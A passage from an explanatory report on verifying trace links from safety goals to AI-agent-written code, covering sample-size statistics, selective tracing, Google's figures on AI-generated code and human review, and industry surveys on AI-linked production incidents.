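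Random sampling can put a limit on the errors that remain. If a share p of all links is false, the chance that n randomly chosen links include no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, with 95 per cent confidence. This is approximately

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Checking a sample of 300 links takes 15 hours. If the reviewer finds no false links, the sample shows that at most about 1 per cent of all links are false. If the reviewer finds one, that limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. Checking 60 links takes only three hours, but finding no false links among them rules out only error rates above 5 per cent.

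In a project with 3,000 links, 1 per cent is still 30 false links, and one of them could be the link from SSR-1 to the torque function. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false link in the sample, and it does not cover links written later by a new model. Sampling is therefore a poor way to approve the links for an ASIL D goal, though it works well for measuring how accurately an agent writes links. Aviation authorities examine representative samples, as they did in Umer's project, but the developer still had to meet every DO-178C objective for the whole product.

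Tracing only the few constraints that matter most takes the least work. A carmaker might keep full chains for SG-1 and for consent to share location history, and none for the seat heating. But backward tracing then stops working, because most of the code has no recorded reason to exist, and an unwanted function looks the same as a harmless one. The carmaker can recover part of the benefit by making all torque commands go through one function and all outgoing data through `export_data`. Engineers could then require a reason for every line in those two places, which is far less work than doing so for the whole car.

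### How companies review agents' code

AI generates 75 per cent of Google's new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by autumn 2025. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that the company has automated some parts of its AI research and development but that "humans remain involved". Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

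That 88 per cent measures how much agents depend on people, not how thoroughly people check the result. An engineer can steer a change with two sentences and never compare the code with a requirement, and the other 12 per cent may also have been reviewed. Still, the figure suggests that for most changes, someone knows what the agent was supposed to do. That person could confirm the trace links while they still remember the purpose, probably in less than three minutes each, but would not count as independent because they helped to make the change.

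No AI company appears to have published a chain of links from a safety goal to the code that implements it. NVIDIA's published links for the SPARK prover come closest, but they do not start from a safety goal. Some companies may keep such links internally, particularly for customers in regulated industries, but outsiders cannot check them. Comparable figures on who reviews agents' code at other AI companies are also hard to find.

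Surveys give a broader picture of software firms, but their sponsors often sell products meant to fix the problems reported. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey by Undo, a debugging company, of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies that develop mission-critical software. The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

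The leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code. They also estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reached production before the team fully understood it. Release cycles were no faster than before AI, according to 79 per cent of the leaders, and 81 per cent reported an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. These are managers' estimates, and there are no comparable hours from before agents, so they do not show how much debugging AI added. The estimates suggest that many of these companies already have more code than their engineers can read properly, and checking trace links would add to that work.

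How well a reviewer understands the code also affects how long each check takes. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a study involving the Anthropic researcher Judy Hanwen Shen, in which developers took a quiz about their code. The gap between those who had used AI and those who had not was widest on debugging questions. A reviewer needs much the same skill to decide whether a line meets the requirement it cites, so three minutes may be too little for someone who has only watched an agent write the code. Good links could make up for some of that missing understanding. Participants in Mäder and Egyed's experiment were also working on other people's code, and the links helped them change it correctly.
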